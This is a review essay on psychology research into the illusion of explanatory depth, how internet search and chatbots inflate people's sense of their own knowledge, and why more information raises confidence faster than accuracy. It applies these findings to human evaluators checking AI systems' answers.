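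Visible parts may also mislead people. Someone holding a can opener can figure out a good deal about it by looking, and may mistake what she could figure out for what she already knows. With complex objects, understanding one level can also make someone feel that she understands the levels below it. Ylikoski gives the example of a car. A person might explain the car by mentioning its brakes, and the brakes by mentioning brake lines and pads, each of which has its own mechanism.

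An evaluator faces some of the same difficulties. Suppose she reads that a court can admit a statement under an exception to the hearsay rule. She now has an explanation of why the AI's answer is right, but the exception may have conditions, and the conditions may have exceptions. Without legal training, she can't easily tell whether she has found them all. The question has a definite answer, but she can't check her explanation against it.

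Ylikoski notes Keil's suggestion that the feeling of understanding helps people decide when to stop looking for information. The feeling would be useful even if it were unreliable, since nobody has time to understand everything completely. An evaluator with an inflated sense of understanding might therefore stop researching before she finds the mistake. That would explain why she misses errors, but wouldn't by itself explain why she becomes more confident while she searches.

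### Knowing what a thing does and knowing how it works

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that an ambiguous question caused part of the drop. When people rate how well they understand a zipper, they may think about what it does and how to use it. When researchers then ask for the physical mechanism, people lower their rating because they are now answering a harder question.

To test this, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked 83 students to rate their understanding of 15 objects and later explain two of them, a zipper and an air pump. Some students received the original instructions. Others were told from the start to rate their knowledge of the objects' physical workings. The drop in ratings after explaining was about 0.6 standard deviations smaller with the specific instructions. The researchers say that it disappeared for the air pump and shrank for the zipper.

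Their analysis of the two objects together makes the result look more certain than it is, because its sample size shows that they counted each student's two ratings as if they came from two different students. But the specific instructions also reduced the drop when they analysed each object separately (p = 0.020 for the zipper and 0.004 for the pump), so the finding doesn't depend on counting the ratings this way, though it still rests on only two objects.

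Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also thought that people might know more than they manage to put into words, so they had some students compare each object with similar ones before explaining it. Contrary to their expectations, these students' ratings fell further than the others'. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suggest that the comparison may have shown the students how much there was to explain. They had no independent judges to assess whether the explanations had improved.

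If people misread the question, the drop in their ratings partly reflects a change of question and is weaker evidence that they overrated their knowledge. But the misreading may itself be a real mistake about one's own understanding, a possibility Rozenblit and Keil considered. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes the misreading as replacing a hard question with an easier one, and points out that everyday language encourages this. For example, a person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect her phone, not how radio waves work.

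The students had also received the same training on the scale as Rozenblit and Keil's participants, so worked examples didn't remove the confusion. Clearer instructions don't always remove the drop in ratings either. In the second experiment of *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, the researchers told people before their first rating to consider whether they could describe how each step causes the next, from start to finish. Ratings still fell from 3.47 to 3.11 after people tried to explain a device. A vague question therefore probably causes only part of the illusion.

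An evaluator could make a similar substitution. If she is asked whether she understands an AI system's answer about contract law, she may instead consider whether she can follow the text. Following the text is much easier than knowing how the legal rule works and when it doesn't apply.

### Explaining one thing lowers ratings of others

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three experiments that cast doubt on the usual account, in which people try to explain a zipper, notice what they don't know about zippers, and correct their rating of how well they understand them. Participants rated their understanding of six things, explained one, and then rated all six again. In the first two experiments, all six were devices. The third used two devices, two natural phenomena and two political or economic questions, such as how trade with China affects the average American.

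The second and third experiments had control groups, which copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The table shows how far the average rating fell on the scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | The thing people explained | The five things they didn't explain | All six things, after copying text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | no control group |
| Second (327 people recruited) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
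| Third (264 people) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

People who tried to explain a zipper became less sure that they understood helicopters. In the third experiment, people who explained how snow forms then raised their ratings of how well they understood snow and lowered their ratings for everything else. The same happened with speedometers. It is hard to see how discovering a gap in one's knowledge of snow could cause this.

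In the second experiment, about half of the drop also appeared in a control group that merely gave a second rating. Ratings of the thing people had explained fell 0.17 points more than the control group's in the second experiment, and only 0.06 points more in the third. The 0.17-point difference just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046) on a one-tailed test, which considers only a difference in the predicted direction. The evidence that explaining lowers ratings of the other five things is much stronger.

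These figures also have weaknesses. Fewer people completed the explaining task than the copying task (119 against 145 in the third experiment), and those who gave up may have been the ones who found explaining hardest. Earlier studies with control groups usually found little or no drop in ratings when participants didn't give an explanation. Wilson also objects that people gave all six second ratings on a single page, which encouraged them to compare the items, whereas Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated each item directly after explaining it.

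In an experiment by Wilson, participants explained six devices and rated their understanding of those and six others. Ratings of the unexplained devices again fell, by even more than ratings of the explained ones. In a second experiment, participants returned after a week, and part of the drop remained, even for devices they hadn't seen before. Explaining these new devices lowered their ratings further. So the drop's spread to unexplained devices doesn't seem to depend on one research group's method or on a mood that passes within minutes.

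The spread has at least two possible explanations. People may hold many separate illusions, and failing to explain one thing may lead them to doubt the others. Or the illusion may be ordinary overconfidence, which any humbling task might reduce. Rozenblit and Keil's results for facts and procedures favour separate illusions, because general overconfidence should have affected those too. But *Broad effects of shallow understanding* cites an unpublished study by Roeder and Nelson in which explaining how to boil an egg, a procedure, lowered people's ratings of other things.

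Wilson mentions regression to the mean as another possible explanation. Very high and very low ratings tend to move towards the average when people repeat them, because some of them were errors. But these errors should cancel out across a whole group, so they can't easily explain why the group's average falls when everyone rates everything again. A tendency to give higher ratings the first time, whatever happens in between, fits the control groups better.

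People may still understand zippers less well than they think. Keil's review of the research, *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), describes ordinary people's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent. But the newer experiments undermine the use of the drop in ratings as a measure of a particular gap. If an evaluator lowered her rating of her understanding of the hearsay rule after trying to explain it, researchers couldn't conclude that she had found a gap in her knowledge of hearsay, because she might lower her rating for Lojban just as much.

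### Less understanding without less conviction

Research on political attitudes comes closest to testing the question that matters for evaluators, which is whether people who realise they understand less than they thought also become less sure of their conclusions. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked people to explain in detail how policies would work. Afterwards, participants rated their own understanding lower and their attitudes became more moderate. People who listed their reasons for supporting or opposing a policy showed no such change.

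The result suggested a simple remedy for overconfident opinions, but it has not replicated well. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two failed attempts to replicate it. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three close replications and found none of the key effects. Walker and colleagues (2023) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*.

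The failures mainly concern the change in attitudes, so they cast little doubt on the original illusion about devices. But they weaken the evidence that people become less sure of their views when they discover how little they understand, and an account of evaluators would need that link. A person can apparently admit that she doesn't know how a flat tax would work and still support it just as firmly, perhaps because her support rests on her values or on people she trusts. An evaluator's confidence in an answer may likewise rest on the AI's reputation, in which case it needn't fall when she discovers that she can't explain the law.

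Political attitudes differ from confidence in a factual answer, because someone who supports a tax out of fairness isn't estimating a probability. An evaluator paid to judge a legal answer has fewer reasons to hold on to a view she can't defend, so the effect that failed to replicate for political attitudes might still appear for evaluators.

### Explaining why a claim is true

In the studies so far, explaining lowered people's ratings of their own understanding. Another line of research found that explaining an event also makes people think it more likely. In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (1977), Ross, Lepper and colleagues gave people the case history of a real psychiatric patient and asked them to explain an event in the patient's later life, such as a suicide or joining the Peace Corps. Some people at first believed the event had happened, and the researchers then told them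 it was invented. Others knew from the start that it was hypothetical and that nobody had any information about the patient's later life.

Both groups then judged the event they had explained to be more likely than people who hadn't explained it did. They had received no new evidence. They had only searched the case history for things that could have led to the event, and a person's history contains details that could explain many different outcomes.

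In his 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Derek Koehler argued that to explain a claim, people must temporarily treat it as true. This changes how they see the problem, how they interpret evidence and what they look for next, and the effects persist when they return to asking whether the claim is true. Just imagining that a claim is true can have the same effects.

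A field experiment shows how large the effects of imagining can be. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) told some residents of an Arizona city about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying those benefits. Later, 47% of those who had imagined the benefits subscribed, compared with 20% of the others. Subscribing is a purchase, not a judgement of truth, so these figures can't be applied to evaluators, but they show that imagining something can affect what people do as well as how they answer a questionnaire.

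The effect depends on how easy the story is to imagine. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked people to imagine catching a disease. People thought they were more likely to catch it when its symptoms were easy to imagine, and less likely when they were hard to imagine. An evaluator reading a fluent AI answer is like the people given easy symptoms, because the AI has already supplied most of the explanation.

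Being able to explain an answer is some evidence for it if wrong answers are harder to explain. But suppose an evaluator can produce a plausible explanation for 95% of an AI system's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. If she was 75% confident in an answer before explaining it, producing an explanation should raise her confidence only to 76%. If she feels much surer than that, she is treating her ability to explain the answer as stronger evidence than it is.

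### What happens if evaluators have to explain the answer?

A developer worried about overconfident evaluators might tell them to "explain the answer" before giving their final verdict. The two lines of research predict different results, depending on how the evaluators interpret that instruction.

In the Lojban question, the AI chose *klaku* over *krixa*. If an evaluator tried to explain how a Lojban sentence fits together and what determines which word belongs in it, she would probably get stuck quickly. The research on explanatory depth predicts that she would then rate her understanding of Lojban lower, and perhaps her understanding of hearsay too. It doesn't firmly predict how her confidence in *klaku* would change, though the failure might make her more cautious if she had relied on her own reasoning.

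It could also make her rely more on the AI. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* describes an earlier experiment in which people tried to explain economic questions and then learned what others thought. After failing to explain, they moved their opinions further towards a consensus when it was attributed to professional economists than when it was attributed to the public. The same thing happened when they had tried to explain something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off. An evaluator who feels ignorant and sees the AI as the expert may accept its answer more readily, so that her confidence in the answer rises while her self-rated understanding falls.

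Alternatively, she could explain why *klaku* is right. She can do this easily by repeating what the AI wrote about the two words. Ross and colleagues' results predict that her confidence would rise whether the answer was right or wrong. It might rise even if she saw the AI's choice as only a suggestion, since people in the 1977 experiments grew more confident in events they knew were hypothetical. Having her explain the other option too might counteract this.

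The second reading is probably more natural for someone who has to give a verdict. It is also closer to what some evaluators in the Recchia study did when they went through the AI's claims looking for pages that agreed. To test which process is at work, researchers could randomly assign each kind of explanation, then ask evaluators to rate both how well they understand the subject and how likely the answer is to be right.

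## Does searching the internet make people think they know more?

Searching the internet for an explanation tends to raise people's ratings of their own understanding, sometimes even on unrelated topics, whereas trying to explain something tends to lower them. The effect of searching can be small, and it seems to depend on how quick and easy the search is. An evaluator who spends 20 minutes checking an AI system's answer online could therefore overestimate how much she knows. It is less clear that this would make her more confident in the answer, because nearly all of the experiments asked people only about themselves.

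### Searching for one topic and rating another

Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported nine experiments in *Searching for explanations* (2015), with questions such as why Swiss cheese has holes, how tornadoes form and how scientists date fossils. In the basic design, some people searched the internet for explanations of everyday things, while others considered the same questions without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain other topics without help, and the people who had searched rated themselves higher.

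The change of topic matters because someone who has just read about zippers does know more about zippers, so a higher rating for zippers could be accurate. But she has learned nothing about tornadoes, so if she now thinks she could explain tornadoes better, only her view of herself has changed.

Fisher, Goddu and Keil also varied the design to test simpler explanations. Ratings rose even when the search failed to find the answer, so the effect didn't depend on learning something or on searching successfully. The effect shrank or vanished when people received a link to the page instead of searching for it, so reading an explanation wasn't enough. Searching also didn't raise people's ratings of how well they could answer questions about their own lives, which the internet couldn't have helped with. If searching had simply made people more confident in general, those ratings should have risen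 too.

People who had just used the internet might have rated what they could explain with its help, assuming they could use it again. The researchers therefore showed people brain scans with different levels of activity and asked which looked most like their own brain. Those who had searched chose scans with more activity. The measure is odd, but people are unlikely to have included the search engine's help when choosing a picture of their own brain.

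Mattes and Pieschl (2022), in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, point out that the 2015 experiments never measured how well people could explain anything. The experiments show that searching raised the ratings, but not how accurate either group's ratings were. The people who hadn't searched may have underrated themselves, although the research on explanatory depth makes that unlikely.

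### Predicting a score without the internet

*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 people. Ward asked general-knowledge questions with short factual answers, which let him compare what people expected to know with what they actually knew.

In the first experiment, people answered ten questions either on their own or with Google. They then rated their own mental abilities on a scale of cognitive self-esteem, which covers thinking, remembering and, as Flanagin and Lew (2023) describe it, the ability to find information stored by someone or something else. Google users had good reason to feel capable of finding information, but they also rated their own memory more highly than the other group did. In the second experiment, Google users also predicted higher scores for themselves than the other group did on another test without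 the internet.

The third experiment in *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022) included that second test. The paper reports that people who had used Google for the first test again expected to do better on the second, but scored no better than anyone else.

They may have based their prediction on their first score. Someone who gets nine answers out of ten with Google's help may expect to do about as well next time, without working out how many of the nine she already knew. Ward's fourth experiment fits this explanation. He told some people who had worked without Google that they had got eight out of ten right. Those who believed him were as confident in their memory as the Google users. Those who didn't were only as confident as people who had worked without Google and received no score. So using Google had about the same effect as people believing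 they had done well. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people with a high opinion of their memory may have found the false score easier to believe.

A good score can't explain why Fisher, Goddu and Keil's participants rated themselves higher after failed searches. The two sets of experiments may have found different effects. Ward's participants may have taken credit for answers they found, whereas Fisher, Goddu and Keil's felt more knowledgeable about things they had never looked up.

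The difficulty of the questions also mattered. In Ward's seventh experiment, using Google on easy questions didn't change how people saw themselves, presumably because they already knew most of the answers. On medium questions, Google users thought they were smarter, had better memories and would know more in future. On hard questions, Sanchez reports only that they expected to know more on similarly hard questions. The questions in the Recchia study were hard for nearly everyone who answered them, so Ward's results give less reason to expect that searching generally raised evaluators' opinion of their own abilities.

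### Slow searches and answers written down first

Ward found two ways to weaken the effect. When people had to write down their own answer before using Google, they rated their abilities lower and predicted lower scores than people who went straight to Google. When he delayed the search results by 25 seconds, people were no more confident in their knowledge than those who hadn't used Google, and they didn't expect to do better on a later test.

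In Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, Ward attributes the effect to Google's speed, which means "we really don't have a chance to think" about what we know. People who have to write something down, or wait 25 seconds for the results, have time to discover that they can't answer.

Irritation could also explain the delay's effect, though Ward's explanation seems more likely. Waiting 25 seconds for every result is irritating, and irritated people may rate everything lower, including themselves. But writing down an answer had a similar effect, and it isn't irritating in the same way.

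Evaluators in the Recchia study worked under conditions more like these than like an ordinary Google search. They had to commit to a rating before researching. Someone who leaves the slider near 50% has admitted that she doesn't know, which should make it harder for her to believe later that she knew all along. Their searches also took much longer than looking up trivia, so if Ward is right about speed, the illusion should be weaker for them.

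His last experiment directly tested people's memory of where their answers came from. People answered 50 questions using their own knowledge, Google or Wikipedia. The Wikipedia group got a direct link to the right page. They all then saw those questions mixed with 20 new ones and said whether each was new, one they had answered from their own knowledge, or one they had answered using the internet. Google users made more mistakes than Wikipedia users, and in particular were more likely to credit themselves with answers they had found online.

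Both groups found the same answers, but the Wikipedia users had to pick theirs out of a page of other text. Ward thinks this reminded them that the knowledge came from somewhere else. An evaluator reading a long page about the hearsay rule is in much the same position, and would probably remember that she got the rule from the page.

### Why would searching have this effect?

Ward's doctoral dissertation, *One with the Cloud* (2013), gives a detailed account of how people lose track of where knowledge came from. It begins with the feeling of knowing, the sense that an answer is somewhere in memory even though it won't come to mind. A person with this feeling searches Google and sees the answer before she can find out whether she would have remembered it. She recognises the answer and concludes that she knew it all along. But recognising an answer is much easier than recalling it, so she may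 be taking credit for an answer she could never have produced herself.

This account fits trivia questions well. It is less convincing for failed searches, which give people no answer to recognise, and for legal or medical questions on which an evaluator has no initial feeling of knowing.

Another explanation treats the internet as a memory partner. Ward's supervisor, the psychologist Daniel Wegner, had developed the theory of transactive memory, in which people who spend a lot of time together divide up what they need to remember. In a 1985 experiment, Wegner, Giuliano and Hertel gave lists of trivial information to dating couples. They kept some couples together for the task and paired the partners in others with strangers. The real couples remembered more between them than the pairs of strangers did, and each partner mostly remembered things that the other didn't.

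Couples can share the work of remembering because each knows what the other is likely to remember. Ward suggests that the internet can play the same role for almost any topic, and that people start to count its abilities as their own because it is fast and unobtrusive. This could explain why even a failed search raises self-ratings, since people would still have used the internet as a memory partner, and why access alone might be enough to raise them. *Too humble for words* cites a review by Rabb and colleagues, which found that when the internet is available, people give higher ratings to their ability to answer factual questions without it.

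Some of the early evidence that people treat the internet as a memory partner has not held up. In 2011, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner tested whether hard trivia questions make people think of the internet. They used a version of the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in and take longer if the word's meaning is already on their mind. A replication published in 2018 failed. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* describes a further attempt, with 117 participants, that also found no clear evidence of the effect. People might still rely on the internet as a memory partner without thinking of it whenever a question is hard, but the theory now has less support.

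The simplest explanation is that people mistake the ease of finding an answer for knowing it. An answer that comes quickly from memory is usually one we know well, but a search engine gives us answers quickly whether we know them or not. *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding* (Hamilton and Qi, 2023) attributes people's inflated confidence in their own knowledge to this ease of retrieval. It points to features such as Google's featured snippets, which save time and effort by displaying an answer directly.

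In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) tested which part of a search raises people's confidence. Across four experiments, people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. In two of the experiments, the researchers tested whether pictures on the web pages caused this and found that they didn't. In the last experiment, some people saw a list of search results with short previews but didn't search themselves. After reading the explanations, they were as confident as the people who had searched.

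People became just as confident without searching, which counts against Fisher's view that the act of searching is responsible. Eliseev and Marsh suggest that glancing at the preview makes the page feel familiar when people read it. That would explain why people overrate how well they understand what they have just read. It is less clear why this familiarity would raise their ratings for unrelated topics, since a preview about zippers shouldn't make tornadoes feel familiar.

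If ease is what matters, a difficult search should lower people's opinion of their knowledge. In *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a dissertation with nine experiments, Eliseev (2022) found that searches that felt awkward did lower confidence when people looked up translations online or solved word-search puzzles. Some evaluators in the Recchia study also had to look up translations, in an online Lojban dictionary. Eliseev's results suggest that this could have made them feel less knowledgeable about Lojban, even as they grew more confident in the AI's translation.

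### How well does the effect replicate?

Several other experiments support the basic finding. In *Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem With and Without Access To Search Tools* (Akgun and Toker, 2025), 164 people rated their cognitive self-esteem with and without access to search tools, and rated it higher with access. Because the same people gave both ratings, some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

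*Information without knowledge*, by Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, reports five experiments that avoid that problem and also measure what people learned. People studied for a quiz either by searching online or by receiving the same information directly. The searchers did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material. So searching left people overconfident in their knowledge relative to those who were given the information.

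Mattes and Pieschl found a weaker effect. They gave 166 people questions from the 2015 experiments and 15 minutes to write each answer in their own words, sometimes with the internet and sometimes without. Before and after writing, people rated their confidence in giving a good answer from 1 to 7. Two independent raters scored the answers from 0 to 7, and overestimation was the confidence rating minus the score.

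Before writing, people overestimated themselves by 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 without it; afterwards, by 0.55 and 0.25. Both differences are small (0.19 and 0.16 standard deviations) and statistically significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.031 and 0.035). A two-tailed test, which allows for a difference in either direction, would roughly double those p-values, putting both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

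Mattes and Pieschl then showed people the raters' scoring guide, and people's ratings became more accurate. So people had overestimated partly because their standard for a good explanation was lower than the raters'. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz found a similar misreading in research on explanatory depth.

In the experiment they were building on, with 184 people, the effect didn't carry over to unrelated questions. People who used the internet gave better answers and overestimated themselves more, but only on the questions where they could use it. Using it in the first part of the experiment didn't change how they rated themselves on new questions in the second. This directly challenges the most surprising part of Fisher, Goddu and Keil's result.

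In a conference poster, *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, Bittner and Storm (2021) also found no conclusive evidence that searching changes people's judgements of what they know. They did replicate the finding that searching for one thing makes people more likely to search for the next, so their procedure could detect some effects of searching, though perhaps not a small change in self-ratings.

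In one experiment, however, people were less willing to say they knew an answer when they had internet access. Neuroscience News' *Internet Access Makes Us Less Willing to Rely on Knowledge* describes how Evan Risko and his team asked about 100 people general-knowledge questions and whether they knew each answer. If participants said they didn't know, they had to look the answer up, so they may have become more cautious because they could check. People can trust their memory and still prefer to look something up when it takes only a few seconds.

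There is fairly good evidence that a quick, successful search makes people overestimate what they know about the topic they searched for. The evidence is weaker for topics they didn't search for, where the original experiments and the later test disagree.

### Do chatbots have the same effect?

Chatbots are even easier to use than search engines because they give a person one clear answer instead of a choice of pages. *Doom Researching* (2026), a conceptual paper, extends the illusion to chatbots by arguing that users may experience the clarity of an AI answer as their own. The paper doesn't test this claim.

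The experiments so far give mixed results. *Mind or Machine?* compared search engines with digital agents, which answer questions in conversation. Using a search engine made people overconfident in their own abilities, but using an agent didn't. In a second experiment, a more humanlike agent may have lowered people's cognitive self-esteem compared with thinking alone. The researchers suggest that conversation makes it clearer which knowledge is the person's and which is the agent's. If so, people are less likely to mistake a chatbot's answers for their own knowledge, because they treat them more like answers from a knowledgeable friend.

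*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) is much larger, with seven experiments and 10,462 people. Those who learned about a topic from an AI-written summary reported shallower knowledge than those who used ordinary web search, even when the summary included live web links. Shiri Melumad, a co-author, writes in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* that learning from a chatbot "feels like effortless learning". If ease alone made people feel knowledgeable, those who read the summaries should have rated their knowledge as deeper than the web searchers did.

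These ratings may have been accurate, since people who read only a summary may well have learned less. The ratings covered only the topic people had studied, so they don't show whether chatbots raise people's opinion of their knowledge in general. And because the comparison was with web search, which may also inflate self-ratings, chatbot users could still have overrated themselves, but by less than web search users.

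People also overestimate how well they do with a chatbot's help. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a study by Daniela da Silva Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues in which people used ChatGPT for logical reasoning. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, participants generally thought they had done better than they had, and often just copied the question into ChatGPT and accepted its solution. They may have made this mistake because they trusted ChatGPT's answers too much, rather than because they confused its knowledge with their own.

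A closer test would have people ask a chatbot about one set of topics and then rate how well they could explain another set without help. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have done this. Such a test would be especially useful for the AI-written summaries that now appear above search results, because they are as fast as a search engine but answer in the style of a chatbot. Research on search engines and research on digital agents predict opposite effects.

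### Feeling knowledgeable and believing a claim

The people in these experiments rated how well they could explain things, how good their memory was, or how many questions they would get right. In Ward's last experiment, participants reported where they had found their answers. None of them rated whether a particular claim was true.

Mattes and Pieschl's question comes closest, since people who are confident that they gave a good answer presumably think most of it is true. But participants were rating their own explanations, which raters scored for how well they connected the parts of a mechanism. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that people judging AI-written text were more confident in their assessments with what it calls dynamic search than with static search or in a control group. But it measured confidence in judgements about the text, not people's view of their own knowledge.

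An inflated sense of knowledge would make an evaluator surer of her own judgement, which could move her verdict in either direction. Suppose she has read several pages about contract law and now feels she understands it fairly well. She may move her slider up if she already leans towards the AI's answer, because she trusts her own agreement more, or down if she doubts the answer, because she feels better qualified to disagree.

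Ward similarly warns that people who feel more knowledgeable after using the internet may rely on intuition in medical or financial decisions and become more entrenched in their views of science and politics. On this view, the illusion would strengthen opinions people already hold. Most evaluators in the Recchia study probably leaned towards the AI's answer by the time they began their research, so the illusion could have raised their confidence in wrong answers, but only because something else had already persuaded them.

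## Does more research raise confidence faster than accuracy?

When people predict uncertain events, extra information often raises their confidence much more than their accuracy. Searching for the answer to a factual question usually improves their accuracy too, but it can raise or lower their belief in a particular false claim, apparently depending on what they find. These studies are closer to the evaluators' task than studies of self-rated understanding, because most of them measure how sure people are of an answer or whether they think a claim is true.

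### Predictions from more and more information

*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes one of the earliest studies, which Stuart Oskamp published in 1965. He gave eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and six undergraduates a four-part case study of "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old war veteran. After each part, they answered the same multiple-choice questions about Kidd and said how confident they were. Average confidence rose from 33% after the first part to 53% after the last, while accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%. Guessing among the five options would have scored 20%.

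Paul Slovic found much the same in 1973 with horse-race handicappers, who predict races professionally or as a serious hobby. As Collins recounts in *Additional information*, Slovic showed them a list of 88 facts about horses and past races and asked them to choose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 they most wanted. They then predicted each race four times, with more of their chosen facts each time. With five facts, they picked the winner 17% of the time and expected to be right 19% of the time, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With ten facts, they were still right 17% of the time but expected 24%. With 40, they were no more accurate, but their confidence had risen above 30%.

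The handicappers had chosen the facts themselves, much as an evaluator chooses what to look up. They had presumably put the most useful ones first, which would explain why the later ones added little. Their mistake was to become more confident as if the later facts were nearly as useful as the first five.

In both studies, people judged the same cases several times, so their confidence may have risen partly because they had thought about each case for longer. The Recchia study has the same weakness.

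Extra information can also make predictions worse. Collins describes how people predicted professional basketball games less accurately when they knew the teams' names as well as their statistics. In a betting experiment by Hall and colleagues, fans who knew the names earned less money but still believed the names had helped. A plausible reason is that a famous name draws attention away from more useful statistics.

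Tsai and colleagues found in three studies that confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. According to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), the participants in one study were college football experts who predicted game results. The handicappers also knew their subject well, so the effect isn't limited to beginners.

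### Why extra facts can add so little

Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for how little of the extra information they can use. A made-up example shows how large the resulting error could be. Suppose each statistic about a football game points to the winner 60% of the time, independently of the others. Someone who goes with the majority of five statistics will be right 68% of the time. If she went with the majority of 25, she would be right 85% of the time. If she reads all 25 but can weigh only five at once, she will still be right 68% of the time, but her confidence may rise to 85% if it depends on how much she has read.

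Real statistics also overlap. A team that scores many points usually wins many games, so once you know its scoring, its win record adds less information than it seems to. Because of this overlap, even someone with a perfect memory would gain less accuracy than in the example. She would need to notice the overlap to avoid overconfidence, just as an evaluator needs to notice when one web page has copied another.

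These limits may matter less for factual questions. A single page may settle a question about the hearsay rule, and an evaluator who finds it can reasonably go from 60% to 95% confident. The prediction studies used outcomes, such as the winner of a horse race, that no amount of information can settle in advance, so they don't measure how much accuracy people gain from searching for an answer that already exists.

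### Doctors and nurses looking for answers

In *The Impact of an Online Evidence System on Confidence in Decision Making*, Westbrook, Gosling and Coiera (2005) had 44 doctors and 31 senior nurses answer questions about eight clinical cases before and after searching online medical sources, which gave 600 answers. Searching raised the doctors' accuracy from 37% to 50% and the nurses' from 18% to 50%.

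Before searching, clinicians were confident or very confident in 56% of their right answers and 34% of their wrong ones. After the clinicians searched, the researchers also asked how confident they were in the evidence they had found. Overall, clinicians with right answers were more confident in their evidence than those with wrong answers. But among clinicians who hadn't known the answer before searching, those whose evidence led them to a wrong answer were as confident in that evidence as those whose evidence led them to a right one.

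More than half of the clinicians who kept a wrong answer after searching were confident or very confident in the evidence they had found. This doesn't show a rise from the 34% recorded before the search, because that figure was for confidence in answers rather than evidence, and the later figure covers only clinicians who didn't change their minds.

A later analysis of the same clinicians, *Do People Experience Cognitive Biases while Searching for Information?* (Lau and Coiera, 2007), used six of the eight cases. After searching, the clinicians changed 146 of 266 wrong answers to right ones, and 30 of 134 right answers to wrong ones. Those who started out wrong were less likely to end up right (55%) than those who started out right (78%). Lau and Coiera attribute this to anchoring, the tendency of a first belief to influence how people interpret later evidence. But people who start with the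 right answer may also know more about the subject, which would help them recognise good evidence.

In *Can Emergency Medicine Residents Reliably Use the Internet to Answer Clinical Questions?*, Krause, Moscati and colleagues tested trainee emergency doctors on 71 questions. They told the trainees to answer only if they were confident enough to act on the answer with a patient, and otherwise to write "unsure". The trainees got 32% right and 28% wrong, and were unsure about 40%. A week later, 33 of them used Google to retry the questions they got wrong or were unsure about. This time they got 59% right and 33% wrong, and were unsure about 8%.

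Krause and colleagues concluded that wrong answers had increased from 28% to 33% and that the internet had given the trainees a false sense of security. But the second test left out every question the trainees had already got right. On the remaining questions, the share of wrong answers fell from about 41%, with the other 59% "unsure", to 33% after the trainees used Google. The researchers' concern is still reasonable, because more than a third of the definite answers on the second test were wrong and the trainees were willing to treat patients based on them.

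### Right and wrong answers to health questions

In *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making*, Lau and Coiera (2008) gave university students a similar test. The questions included whether vitamin C helps prevent colds and whether people can catch hepatitis B from a kiss on the cheek. The students answered, searched reliable medical sources for about six minutes on average, and answered again. They rated their confidence on a four-point scale from "not confident" to "very confident". The analysis covered 928 answers from 211 students.

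Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The share of answers in which students were confident or very confident rose from 62% to 96% for right answers and from 55% to 82% for wrong ones. At first sight, this resembles the result in the Recchia study, where confidence also rose for both right and wrong answers.

However, the two confidence figures for wrong answers describe different sets of answers. The 360 wrong answers before the search included 147 "don't know" responses. The 167 after the search included none, because the researchers had removed everyone who still answered "don't know". Since people who don't know an answer are usually less confident, removing them probably raised the confidence figure after the search.

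Even without the "don't knows", comparing these two sets of wrong answers would be misleading. A perfectly calibrated student who is 60% confident in each of 100 answers will have 40 wrong. If she researches them all, changes some, and ends up 90% confident in each, she will have ten wrong. Her average confidence in her wrong answers will have risen from 60% to 90%, even though she judged the evidence correctly, because she dropped most of her wrong answers and kept only those for which the evidence was misleading.

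A fairer test is to track the wrong answers people gave at the start. Excluding "don't knows", the students began with about 213 wrong answers and corrected 117 of them (55%). Their average confidence in their original wrong answers therefore almost certainly fell, as it should when people search good sources.

The students who stayed wrong tended to become more confident. For 108 of these answers, Lau and Coiera compared confidence before and after the search. It rose for 56, fell for 15 and stayed the same for 37. Up to 27 of these students had first answered "don't know", so it is unsurprising if their confidence rose. But even if all 27 became more confident, that leaves 29 rises and 15 falls among the rest. For answers that were right both times, confidence rose in 419 cases and fell in only five, so the students responded differently to good and bad evidence.

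Lau and Coiera conclude that confidence is not a good sign that an answer is right, though their data suggest it is of some use. After the search, 84% of the answers that students were confident or very confident in were right, compared with 53% of the others. But the students were confident or very confident in 93% of their answers, so someone who checked only the other 7% would have found 30 of the 167 mistakes.

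The researchers then showed students how earlier participants had answered and let them change their own answers. Students who were less sure changed 34% of their answers, while those who were confident or very confident changed only 6%. Confidence after a search may therefore make people less open to correction, but the confident students were also right more often, so they had less need to change.

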